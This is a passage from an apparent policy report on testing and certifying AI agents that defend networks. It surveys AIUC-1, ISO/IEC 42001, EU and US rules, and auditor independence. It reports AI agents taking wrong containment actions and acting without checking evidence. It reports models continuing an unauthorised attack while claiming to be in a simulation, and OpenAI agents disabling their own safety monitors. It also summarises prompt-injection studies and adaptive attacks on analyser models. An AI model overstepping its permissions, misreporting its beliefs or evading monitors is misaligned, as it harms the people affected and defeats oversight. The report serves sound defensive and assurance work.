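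Attackers have already tried to mislead AI analysers by putting text in malware. *ALIBI* (2026) cites an example found in 2025, which failed because the model detected the attempt.

Researchers have had more success. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, planted text in security logs and had a small, older model classify the events, summarise them or recommend a response. Dai and Guerra-Manzanares (2026), in *StateFence*, tested whether planted text changed how serious four newer models judged an incident to be. The four studies that measured prompt injection with and without defences, or in a live simulation, counted different things, so their rates are not directly comparable:

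| Study | What counted as a successful attack | Without a defence | With a defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandey and Bhujang | The model called an attack harmless, left it out or advised doing nothing | 27% on average | 12% on average |
| Dai and Guerra-Manzanares | The model misjudged an incident that it got right without the planted text | 19–25% | 2–6% |
| Shah | The agent carried out a planted command | 0–86% | 0–30% |
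| Barnes | The agent acted on a detail found only in the planted text | 15–25% for the most effective type | Not tested |

The defences clearly help, but the best results may not carry over to other settings. Dai and Guerra-Manzanares protected severity ratings partly with fixed, hand-written rules for the kinds of incident in their test. Shah's defence was the instruction not to fix anything, which would defeat the purpose of an agent bought to respond to attacks. Filtering out suspicious text may also remove evidence, such as a web address that an analyst might need.

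A laboratory that used a fixed list of planted texts could get a falsely reassuring result. In Canale's tests, fixed texts never made Gemini 4 close an attack alert that it would otherwise have passed on. An attacker who adapted the text to each case got it to close 17% of such alerts on the first attempt, though further attempts added none. With a cheaper Google model, the attacker's success rate rose from 22% on the first attempt to 56% within eight. Against the complete system, the attacker failed to hide any of seven attacks from the analysts, because each one set off another alert that the attacker could not influence. Seven attacks are too few to establish that this protection is reliable.

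An agent with high privileges can also do damage without any help from an attacker. Barnes ran four models through 40 simulated incidents each and recorded their containment actions, such as isolating a computer, blocking an address or resetting a user's account:

| Model | Incidents with any containment action | Incidents with a wrong one | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 3.07 |
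| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 3.45 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 2.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 2.37 |

All four models identified the real threat when they acted, but they often acted against uninvolved computers and users too. They took roughly half or more of their actions without first looking at any trustworthy evidence about the target. The model with the fewest wrong actions got the lowest score, because the scoring limited the penalty for wrong actions and had no penalty for failing to contain the attack. A certificate that reported only the score would have steered buyers away from that model. All four models are now old, and newer ones may show more restraint.

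Requiring approval for every action would prevent many of these mistakes, but it would slow the response. In Canale's simulation, automatic containment stopped 17 attacks, typically within nine minutes, while human review of every alert stopped 32 but typically took 29 minutes. Of the 16 automatic actions taken each day, two hit harmless activity. How much approval to require depends on how quickly an attack could spread and how much harm a wrong action would do, and both differ between companies.

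### Where an agent is easier to assess

Firewall certification assumes, without testing, that administrators will behave as they should. A laboratory can test an agent's behavior by running it through the same incident 299 times with no memory of the earlier attempts, which would hardly be possible with a human administrator. It can also record every search and action, as Tsegai and colleagues did for 6,235 investigations. Those records revealed the link between empty searches and missed attacks, which the final verdicts alone would not have shown.

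Evaluators can also replay part of an incident with different evidence, as Anthropic did by restarting its models from chosen points in the records. When it added clues that the attack was not authorised, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Claude Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous. The internal research model had stopped by itself in the original incident but carried on in most replays. Its good behaviour may therefore have been luck, which nobody could have learned from the original record alone.

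The agent's own explanations are less reliable than its actions. Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), treated the incidents mainly as operational failures because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. The company later concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. An automated monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning missed the incident because it also relied too heavily on what the model said.

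Replays have practical limits too. The laboratory needs the same version of the model and a copy of what the connected systems contained at the time, and a vendor that has moved to a new model may no longer offer the old one. The agent must also be unable to tamper with the records. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that two of its agents had disabled or weakened their own monitoring during internal coding work, and that the company had no satisfying explanation.

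## What do today's assessments of AI agents test?

Companies that sell AI agents can already get a certificate, AIUC-1, that depends partly on testing the agent itself with attacks. It is named after the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that launched with the aim of providing insurance, audits and certification for AI agents (Fortune, 2025). Most other schemes that could apply to a defensive agent mainly assess the organisation behind the product, or predate such agents.

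### What AIUC-1 requires

In July 2026 the company sent its requirements to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* lists 51 of them in six areas. Six of the 51 are tests that outside experts must carry out at least every three months:

| Area | Requirements | Outside tests | An example that matters for a defensive agent |
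|---|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | 0 | Limit the data that the agent can reach |
| Security | 10 | 1 | Test resistance to prompt injection |
| Safety | 12 | 3 | Test for risks that the vendor has listed itself |
| Reliability | 4 | 2 | Test whether the agent takes unauthorised actions |
| Accountability | 15 | 0 | Keep logs of what the agent did |
| Society | 2 | 0 | Prevent misuse for cyber attacks |

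For the other 45, an auditor examines evidence that the vendor has the required policies and safeguards. Sensiba, one of the accredited audit firms, writes that auditors must review production code, configuration and logs. But a vendor can meet some requirements with little more than a document. For the requirement on misuse for cyber attacks, for example, the main evidence is test results from the underlying AI model's developer, which may be a different company.

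The test of unauthorised actions suits a defensive agent well. Testers try to make the agent misuse its tools, reach restricted information or make decisions outside its intended scope. They could plant text in a log to see whether the hypothetical company's agent would isolate a server without asking an analyst.

However, AIUC-1 distinguishes between safeguards that a vendor should have and ones it may have. Logs that reveal tampering and human approval for sensitive actions are both in the second group. A vendor could apparently get a certificate for an agent that isolates servers without asking anyone and keeps logs that somebody could alter unnoticed.

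None of the 51 requirements is specifically about whether an agent recognises attacks. The vendor could cover this by listing "closing an alert about a real attack" among its own risks, and outside experts would then have to test for that risk. If the vendor leaves it out, the agent could pass while missing most intrusions. Common Criteria vendors had the same freedom before protection profiles.

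### Getting and keeping the certificate

The vendor decides which agent to have certified. According to Schellman, the first accredited auditor, AIUC's team then looks for gaps in the vendor's evidence and safeguards and helps address them. AIUC runs the technical tests, while the auditor examines the evidence and writes a report. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes BSI's part as an audit of governance, policies, processes and operational controls. (This BSI is a British standards company, not the German security office that certifies chips.) AIUC then reviews the material and issues the certificate. The whole process typically takes four to eight weeks.

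To keep an AIUC-1 certificate, the vendor needs a full audit every year and new tests at least every quarter. By comparison, an American firewall certificate usually lasts two years. AIUC also revises the standard every quarter, so it can add new kinds of attack quickly. For instance, Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* notes that the January 2026 revision introduced controls for voice agents. However, certificates from different quarters may rest on different requirements, so buyers need to know which release applied.

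An agent can change a lot in the three months between outside tests. AIUC-1 requires the vendor to define which changes need formal approval, such as a new model, a material change to the agent's instructions, or the removal of a safeguard. The vendor must test those changes itself before release and name the person who approves them. But the July requirements don't call for an outside test of such a change before the next quarterly round. A vendor could switch models the day after a test, and customers would have to rely on the vendor's own checks for up to three months.

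AIUC is stricter in its advice to financial regulators. It recommends that banks reassess an agent, at least in part, after changes to its model, instructions, tools, permissions or monitoring. It also says that a vendor's certificate doesn't show whether a particular bank has configured and controlled the agent properly. The Ware Report made the same distinction between certifying a design and certifying an installation, and AIUC accepts that a certificate like its own is no substitute for certifying the installation.

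### Who has been certified?

The public examples come from several industries. Recraft (2025), which generates images, announced its certificate in December 2025. LRQA, an assurance company that works with AIUC, names UiPath (office automation), Intercom (customer service) and ElevenLabs (synthetic voices) as early adopters. The newest example is BlackLine, whose agents handle companies' finances. Bramwell (2026) reported its certification on 18 November in *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*.

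None of these companies sells an agent whose main job is to defend networks. The closest is Cursor, a programming tool whose agents write code and run commands. According to the company's own account, *Cursor earns AIUC-1 certification for agent security and reliability* (Moras), the testers tried a representative business configuration and checked, among other things, whether the agents would run unsafe commands or delete data. A defensive agent poses similar risks, but it also has to judge whether an alert is real, which Cursor's agents don't.

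More buyers are likely to come across AIUC-1. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that had contributed to the standard, began letting certified companies show an AIUC-1 mark in its public registry. In October the AICPA, the American accountants' body that governs SOC 2 reports, formed a partnership with AIUC (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes the result as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1.

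### The incentives behind AIUC-1

Under AIUC-1, as under the Common Criteria, the vendor chooses the auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC has more roles than any single body in the older schemes. It writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to certified companies. No outside body accredits the scheme. Zeltser compares this arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and ratings became inflated.

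AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. This argument is strong if AIUC pays the claims itself, but weaker if it only arranges the policies and another insurer carries the risk.

Insurance could still produce a record of what happens after certification, which the Common Criteria never had. If the insurer also covered similar agents without a certificate, comparing the claims would give some idea of whether certified agents cause fewer losses. However, careful vendors may be more likely to seek certificates, which could bias the comparison.

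AIUC is open about its commercial interest. It also warns regulators that relying on a small number of assurance providers or testing methods can become "a source of correlated false confidence". The warning applies to AIUC-1 too, because AIUC runs the technical tests. If its scenarios miss a kind of attack, every certified agent may have the same weakness.

### What would 5,000 clean tests prove?

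It is hard to find out how many tests an agent has to pass. AIUC's requirements don't specify a number. One reported figure is more than 5,000 simulations, while LRQA writes of thousands every quarter and Moras of several thousand over two rounds.

The results are also only partly public. Cursor offers its report, including detailed results, through an online portal for people assessing its security. But in its announcement, Cursor says only that it passed and that its safeguards held, without giving the number of failures or the pass mark. Sensiba describes a process in which the vendor fixes the weaknesses found in testing before it gets the certificate. As with firewall certification, a final pass doesn't show how much the evaluation improved the product.

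Even 5,000 independent tests without a single failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that an agent's failure rate is below about 0.06%. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of passing every test is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/5,000, or 0.06%. An agent with that failure rate that handled 10,000 alerts a day would fail about six times a day.

The true rate could be much lower, but 5,000 tests can't show that. It would take about 30,000 tests without a failure to show that the agent fails less than once a day, and 11 million to show that it fails less than once a year. Canale's tests cost under a cent per alert, so 11 million would cost less than $110,000. That might be affordable, but inventing 11 million different and realistic cases would be much harder.

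Even the figure of six a day assumes that all the tests look for the same kind of failure and that none of them repeats another. AIUC-1 has six kinds of outside test, and testers may also produce many scenarios by rewording a few. Both reduce what the tests can show:

| What the 5,000 clean tests consist of | Tests that count | Limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
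| Independent tests for one kind of failure | 5,000 | 0.06% | 6 |
| Six kinds of test in equal numbers, each for a different failure | 833 per kind | 0.36% | 36 of each kind |
| 50 scenarios, each reworded 100 times with no effect on the result | 50 | 6% | About 600 |

If an agent fails 20 of 5,000 scenarios and the vendor then changes it, a clean second round on the same scenarios shows mainly that those 20 problems are gone. To support the 0.06% limit, the testers would need to run 5,000 new scenarios after the last change.

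### When an attacker chooses the inputs

The calculation also assumes that the agent's daily work is a random sample of the same kinds of cases as the tests, but an attacker has no reason to choose inputs at random. Suppose that one in 10,000 ways of phrasing a planted instruction reliably fools the agent. Testers who try 5,000 phrasings at random have a 61% chance of missing every one that works. An attacker who finds one can use it every time, so the agent's failure rate against that attacker is close to 100%, compared with 0.01% for phrasings chosen at random.

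Finding an attack that works may not take long. An agent with a failure rate right at the 0.06% limit would have a 95% chance of failing at least once in 5,000 random attempts. An attacker who learns from each attempt can do much better than chance. In Canale's tests, Gemini 4 resisted a fixed list of planted texts but not texts adapted to each case.

AIUC-1 has requirements that should slow such a search, including limits on how often users can query an agent and on the technical details vendors publish. These help less if the attacker can buy the same product and practise on it privately. The outside testers can also adapt their attacks, and AIUC-1 calls for structured red-teaming as well as prompt injection tests. A certificate's value as evidence of resistance to attack therefore depends more on how hard the testers searched than on how many scenarios they ran. A buyer would learn more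 from the hours the testers spent, the access they had and the best attack they found than from a count of 5,000 passes.

### Certificates for the organisation

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, covers how an organisation assigns responsibility for its AI, assesses the risks and reviews its own work. Accredited certification bodies audit the organisation against it, so it involves more outside oversight than AIUC-1. But as Zeltser notes, the certificate applies to the management system, not to any agent's behaviour.

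In August 2026 BlinkOps (2026), which sells AI to security teams, announced that it had been certified to this standard. The company presented the certificate as an answer to customers who ask how they can know that its AI is "governed responsibly", which is a fair description. Customers who want to know how often the agent isolates the wrong computer need different evidence, because a well-run company can still sell an agent that makes bad decisions.

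The Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI programme is built around a public registry where companies show which standards they meet. The programme uses the Alliance's own catalogue of AI controls, and the registry also accepts ISO/IEC 42001 certificates (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). The Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* begin with a control that requires an organisation to establish, document, approve and maintain audit policies. Other controls deal with threats specific to AI, and auditors examine how organisations implement them. A listing makes this information easier to find and compare, but it doesn't mean that anyone has tested the company's agent by attacking it unless the listing also has the AIUC-1 mark.

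### European rules

All of these assessments are voluntary. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, by contrast, sets compulsory security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU, most of which apply from 11 December 2027. Under the text adopted in 2024, a product must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on sale, and its manufacturer must deal with flaws found later. How much outside checking it gets depends on its core function:

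| Class | Security products in it | Who checks the product |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Smart cards and secure elements | The European Commission can require a certificate from a European scheme |
| Important, class II | Firewalls, intrusion detection and prevention systems | An outside body, directly or through a European certificate |
| Important, class I | Antivirus software, systems that collect and analyse security events | The manufacturer, if it fully applies recognised standards; otherwise as in class II |
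| Default | Products outside the listed classes | The manufacturer |

The hypothetical company's agent could be classified in several ways. It blocks intruders, like an intrusion prevention system in class II, and analyses security events, like the systems in class I. Its vendor might argue that neither is its core function, because other products detect the attacks and the firewall blocks them. If regulators accepted this, the vendor could carry out its own assessment of the agent, even though the agent can change the rules of a firewall that needs an outside check.

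Whether the Act covers an agent also depends on how the vendor delivers it. The Act covers remote processing that a product needs in order to work, so it would probably cover an agent that runs on the vendor's servers but depends on software on customers' computers. It may not cover a purely online service, though customers might see little difference between the two.

The Act also requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, meaning a change that affects whether the product meets the requirements or alters its intended purpose. A new AI model could easily count as one. But someone, initially the vendor, would have to test the new model to find out whether it still met the requirements.

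The EU's AI Act is less likely to apply to defensive agents. It puts its strictest duties on high-risk systems, which include safety components used to manage critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supply. A May 2026 agreement postponed those duties to December 2027. The preamble to the version adopted in 2024 says that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components, so an agent that only defends a power company's network would probably not be subject to the high-risk rules.

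This exemption depends on what an agent is for, not on what it could do. If an agent at a water company wrongly isolates the computer that controls the pumps, the damage is the same whether or not the agent was meant for cybersecurity. But the Act's articles define a safety component partly by whether its failure would endanger people or property, and a preamble can guide how an article is read but can't override it. So there is some room to argue that such an agent is covered.

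A vendor that wants a European certificate could use the European Common Criteria scheme (EUCC), which has applied since February 2025. Its two levels are "substantial", which corresponds to AVA_VAN.1 and 2, and "high", which corresponds to AVA_VAN.3 to 5. EUCC inherits the Common Criteria's main strength, which is that it states the level of attacker the product must resist. It also inherits the reliance on a fixed product and a security target.

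### American rules

NIST has published more guidance on agents than requirements for their vendors. As Zeltser notes, its AI Risk Management Framework is guidance and offers no direct route to a certificate. The same is true of its Cyber AI Profile, a 2025 draft that applies NIST's general cybersecurity guidance to AI. NIST also runs an AI Agent Standards Initiative to encourage common standards for agents, including their security and identity.

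The work most likely to affect a defensive agent is a set of control overlays that NIST proposed in August 2025. An overlay adapts NIST's catalogue of security controls to a particular use, and the proposal included one for single agents and another for several agents working together. FedRAMP's older process and many agencies' own rules are based on that catalogue. If agencies adopted the overlays, vendors would have to show that they had the relevant controls, and an assessor would check. The overlays wouldn't by themselves specify how many attacks an agent must withstand.

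NIAP would need a protection profile for defensive agents to certify one as a separate product. If a firewall vendor added an agent to a certified firewall, the existing profile for network devices would not cover the agent's judgement. Customers might then be free to switch on the untested agent without losing the certified configuration, as they can with web address filtering on PAN-OS.

### Documents, functions or exploitability

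These schemes differ most in whether anyone has to attack the product:

| Scheme | Are the documents complete? | Do the functions work? | Can an attacker get through? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | Yes | Partly; detection of attacks only if the vendor lists it as a risk | Tested every quarter, with no published standard for how strong the attacker is |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Yes, for the organisation | Not tested | Not tested |
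| STAR for AI | Yes | Partly, through checks on controls | Not tested, unless the company also has AIUC-1 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Yes | Yes, though the vendor may be the one who checks | No known exploitable flaws at the time of sale |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes | Yes, including accuracy | Partly, but most defensive agents are probably exempt |
| EUCC | Yes | Yes, for functions in the security target | Tested against an attacker of stated ability |
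| NIST's overlays | Yes | Depends on the assessor | Depends on the assessor |
| FedRAMP 20x | Partly replaced by automated evidence | Yes, for the provider's chosen measures | Mostly the provider's own judgement |

EUCC's question is the most useful in the last column, but an AI agent might be unable to pass the evaluation. A planted sentence that anyone could write in a few minutes would score almost nothing on the scheme's scale of attack potential, so an agent it could fool would fail at every grade. A vendor could avoid this by stating in the security target that no attacker can write to the logs and emails the agent reads. The agent might then be certified, but the assumption is false in any network where outsiders can send email.

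## What would assurance for AI defensive agents have to do differently?

A useful scheme for AI agents would have to drop the false assumption that outsiders can't write to the data the agents read. Most of its other requirements also follow from failures of the older schemes. Every requirement has a drawback, and some conflict with each other.

### State what the agent may do, and where

A certificate for an agent should list the actions it may take alone, the tools it can use and the environment in which the laboratory tested it. Otherwise evaluators may overlook an important part, like the banking software on the IBM 4758. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, in which an auditor correctly assesses one part of a system but draws the wrong conclusion about the whole. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm once it can use a series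 of tools over many hours.

The certificate would still need some assumptions, because a laboratory can't reproduce every network. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) gives an example from factory safety. An infrared camera can detect workers only if their body heat is visible, so the factory may have to restrict what they wear. The factory can check and enforce that assumption. If a scheme accepted only assumptions that the buyer can check, vendors could no longer assume that outsiders never write to the agent's inputs.

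Listing conditions makes the certificate narrower. A vendor whose customers use four detection systems and allow three different sets of actions would have 12 combinations to evaluate. Buyers could also object that a long list of conditions gives the vendor an excuse, because almost every company will break one sooner or later. The list should therefore be short, and the evaluation should test what happens when a condition fails. If a log feed stops, for instance, the agent should detect this and pass the alert to an analyst.

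### Attack the whole agent

Leidos tested the PAN-OS firewall only against an attacker of basic ability. Agents need testing by skilled attackers who can target the model, its instructions, its tools, the approval rule and the monitoring together. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. Apollo, which tests AI models for covert misbehaviour, also writes that tests of a finished model could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development.

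Testers should adapt their attacks to the agent instead of working through a fixed list, and the certificate should record their time, their access and the successful attack that took the fewest resources.

If such testing took three person-months, as much as a smart-card chip needs at the highest grade, and the vendor changed models four times a year, testing each new model would occupy one person full time. That person could still miss a flaw, as about 80 evaluations missed EUCLEAK. The most important limits on an agent should therefore hold even after an attacker has fooled the model. For example, a separate program can refuse to isolate a server without an analyst's approval, even if an attacker has tricked the model into requesting it.

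### Check each installation

Firewall certificates assume that customers install and manage the product properly, although the Ware Report recommended that somebody check. For an agent, testers could check this with a few harmless exercises on the customer's own network. They could stage an attack on a spare laptop, switch off a log feed, send an email with a planted instruction and connect a server missing from the inventory.

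If the exercises took two days per customer, a vendor with 500 customers would need 1,000 days of testing, compared with about 60 working days for a three-month laboratory evaluation. Small companies may not be able to afford outside testers. The vendor could package the exercises for customers to run themselves, but the people who installed the agent may be reluctant to look for their own mistakes. An outside team could repeat the exercises at a random sample of customers, which would cost much less than visiting them all.

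### What auditors take on trust

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of AI companies. At higher levels the auditor sees more, works for longer and takes less on trust:

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor takes on trust | Rough cost | When feasible, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; can query the system and see some internal information | Most of what the company says | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
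| AAL-2, moderate | Months; internal documents, samples of logs, staff interviews | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
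| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, unannounced inspections, tests of hardware | That nobody has a completely new way to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, an auditor might report finding no evidence, in three weeks of testing, that a system can help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor could also report repeating the company's own tests and confirming that the company followed its release rules. Audits at either level can catch mistakes and carelessness, but a company that set out to deceive the auditor could probably succeed.

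The top two levels are meant to catch deception, but the methods for doing so are not ready. An AAL-3 auditor has to be sure that the company isn't secretly training a large model. This requires a full account of how the company uses its computing power, backed by cryptographic records that are hard to forge. For AAL-4, the company would also need tamper-evident logs across its whole infrastructure and hardware that can prove what it is running. Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible when they wrote, and their projected dates depend on significant investment starting soon.

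Much of this does not apply to a single agent. A company buying the hypothetical agent has little need to know about secret training runs, but it does need to know what the evaluators took on trust, and a certificate could easily list that. Two of the methods would also work for agents. AAL-2 auditors use statistical signatures to check that the model they examined is the one customers get, and at AAL-3, findings lapse automatically after a material change.

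Protecting logs from tampering, an AAL-4 measure, is much easier for an agent than for an AI company. A customer can send the agent's logs to a separate system, where the agent can't alter them, without rebuilding anything else. The model is harder to examine. If a security vendor builds its agent on another company's model, it can't give auditors access that it doesn't have, so they depend on what the model's developer allows.

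### Outsiders inside AI companies

Some model developers have started to allow more. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company was giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and works in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can require it to redact some sensitive information.

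METR had already been working at Anthropic since August to study whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes eleven weeks of work by the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, including about fifteen staff interviews. METR shared its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

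A British House of Commons committee asked for the full report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December but acknowledged that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Redactions don't always matter this much. METR (2026) had reviewed another Anthropic report in March and found that its five redactions hid little that would have helped the public understand the risk.

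OpenAI's programme is narrower. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, the company named four assessors:

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
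| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of training by trial and reward | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

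Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has six weeks, and its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to act voluntarily, but concludes that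 the programme falls short of Altman's pledge.

More auditors should arrive soon. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. On 3 December they agreed that each company would set up an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the month. There is no penalty for missing the date (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). The control standards are not due until January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), so companies may choose their auditors before anyone has settled what to audit. The accord covers only the companies that signed it, not a security vendor that builds an agent on one of their models.

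The best idea in these programmes for assuring agents is letting evaluators publish the limits of their work. Transluce will report what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. If FedRAMP's reviewers had published a similar list for GCC High each year, agencies would have known about the missing diagrams long before the authorisation.

### Separate the evaluator's income from the verdict

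METR and Transluce take no payment from the companies for this work, which removes the conflict of interest seen in the Common Criteria and in TRUSTe's privacy seals. METR can afford to work unpaid because it raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

Independence takes more than money, though. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. The last point is the strongest, since a bank can't withdraw access from its government examiners. The concern about social ties is also serious, but METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic publicly. In May, METR (2026) agreed with one of the company's reports that a certain risk was very low, but called the evidence "inadequate to establish this". That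 criticism did Anthropic little harm, because METR accepted the conclusion. A better test of METR's independence will come when it thinks a profitable model is too dangerous to use.

Donors are unlikely to pay for tests of every commercial security agent. Vendors could instead pay into a common fund, from which a certification body would assign and pay laboratories, as in the Gujarat pollution trial. Evaluators would then need rights that the vendor can't revoke during an evaluation. Brundage and colleagues also want evaluators to observe a cooling-off period before moving to or from the industry, which could shrink the small pool of experts. The main danger of a central fund is that vendors could no longer switch from a slow laboratory to another, and slowness ended the Orange Book's government evaluations.

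### Arguments or checklists

An evaluator can judge the results against a checklist or an assurance case. An assurance case is a structured argument for a specific claim that states its evidence and assumptions so an auditor can examine each step. Here is a short one for the hypothetical agent.

**Claim:** the agent cannot isolate a server without an analyst's approval.

1. A separate program enforces the approval rule, whatever the model decides. The evidence is a review of the code and a record of attempts to get around it.
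2. The agent cannot change that program or the company's inventory of servers. The evidence is a test of its permissions.
3. The inventory lists every server. The evidence is a monthly scan of the network.

An assessor using a checklist would mark "yes" for whether a person approves sensitive actions. The argument makes it clear that the third step is the weak one, because the rule would not protect an unlisted server such as the old payroll laptop.

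Adler and Klaes explain why checklists work poorly for AI. Standards for industrial machinery sort safety functions into levels and prescribe measures for each level in tables. The tables were written for conventional software and don't specify how effective each measure must be. At the strictest level, a function may fail once in every 10,000 to 100,000 uses, whereas AI models for common classification tasks are wrong between one time in ten and one time in 1,000, even after developers have taken many of the usual precautions. Applying more of the listed measures would not close that gap. In an assurance case, a vendor can instead argue that other safeguards catch the model's mistakes. Cases can also be combined, so the vendor's argument could include the model developer's, provided that each meets the other's assumptions.

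Long arguments can look stronger than they are. If an argument has ten independent steps, each 95% likely to hold, the chance that all ten hold is about 60%.

A more serious objection is that auditors may judge the same case differently. The Justice Department and FedRAMP disagreed about GCC High for years. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Many of a buyer's questions about a defensive agent are easier to settle because a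 tester can observe the result, such as whether a server went offline.

Checklists and assurance cases work best together. A checklist is better for simple facts that an evaluator might overlook. For example, an item on the source of a random number generator's key could have caught the fixed keys that vendors described in public documents. The assurance case should then explain how such facts support a claim about the agent. To measure how much the results depend on the auditor, a certification body could give one case in ten to a second team and publish how often the two teams disagree.

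### When the agent changes

The CrowdStrike outage showed that a seemingly minor change can bring down a certified product. An agent's certificate should therefore lapse as soon as its model, instructions, tools or privileges change. AIUC-1, by contrast, may leave such changes to the vendor's own tests for up to three months.

But a strict rule can do harm, as FIPS 140 did by favouring flawed modules over patched ones. If a new model came out every three months and each evaluation took six, an agent would be two models behind when it was certified. The delay could leave defenders with an agent worse at spotting attacks, and perhaps less safe, since newer models took severely harmful actions less often when Anthropic recreated one of its incidents.

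A lapse doesn't have to switch the agent off. It could keep investigating and recommending actions while an analyst approves each one. The new model would then earn back the right to act alone, starting with the actions that are easiest to undo:

| Action | If the agent is wrong | Check before a new model may do it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate a laptop or block an outside address | An analyst can undo it in minutes | The vendor's automated tests, some of which an outside laboratory repeats |
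| Close an alert | An analyst can reopen it, but the intruder may have taken data by then | Planted attacks on the customer's network |
| Isolate a server or delete a firewall rule | Customers may lose service, or an intruder may get in | A full test by skilled attackers |

The case for lighter checks on the first row is strong because automatic containment was much faster than human review in Canale's simulation, and an analyst can quickly reconnect a laptop.

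Reversible mistakes can still add up, however, and isolating every laptop would stop the company from working. The lighter checks should therefore apply only if a separate program limits how many laptops the agent can isolate in an hour. But a fast-spreading attack could infect more computers than the agent is allowed to isolate, so an analyst would need to be able to raise the limit quickly.

A scheme should also restrict a new agent's use until the review ends, so that customers don't come to depend on it first, as agencies did on GCC High. Any number of customers could use an unreviewed agent for advice, but only a small group could let it act alone, and the vendor would have a deadline for supplying evidence. New vendors could fairly complain that this protects established competitors whose agents are already certified. Giving the reviewers a deadline too would partly address this. If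 they missed it, the vendor could let a fixed number of additional customers use the agent to act alone, still far too few to make refusing certification impractical.

### Publish results, track shared models and withdraw certificates

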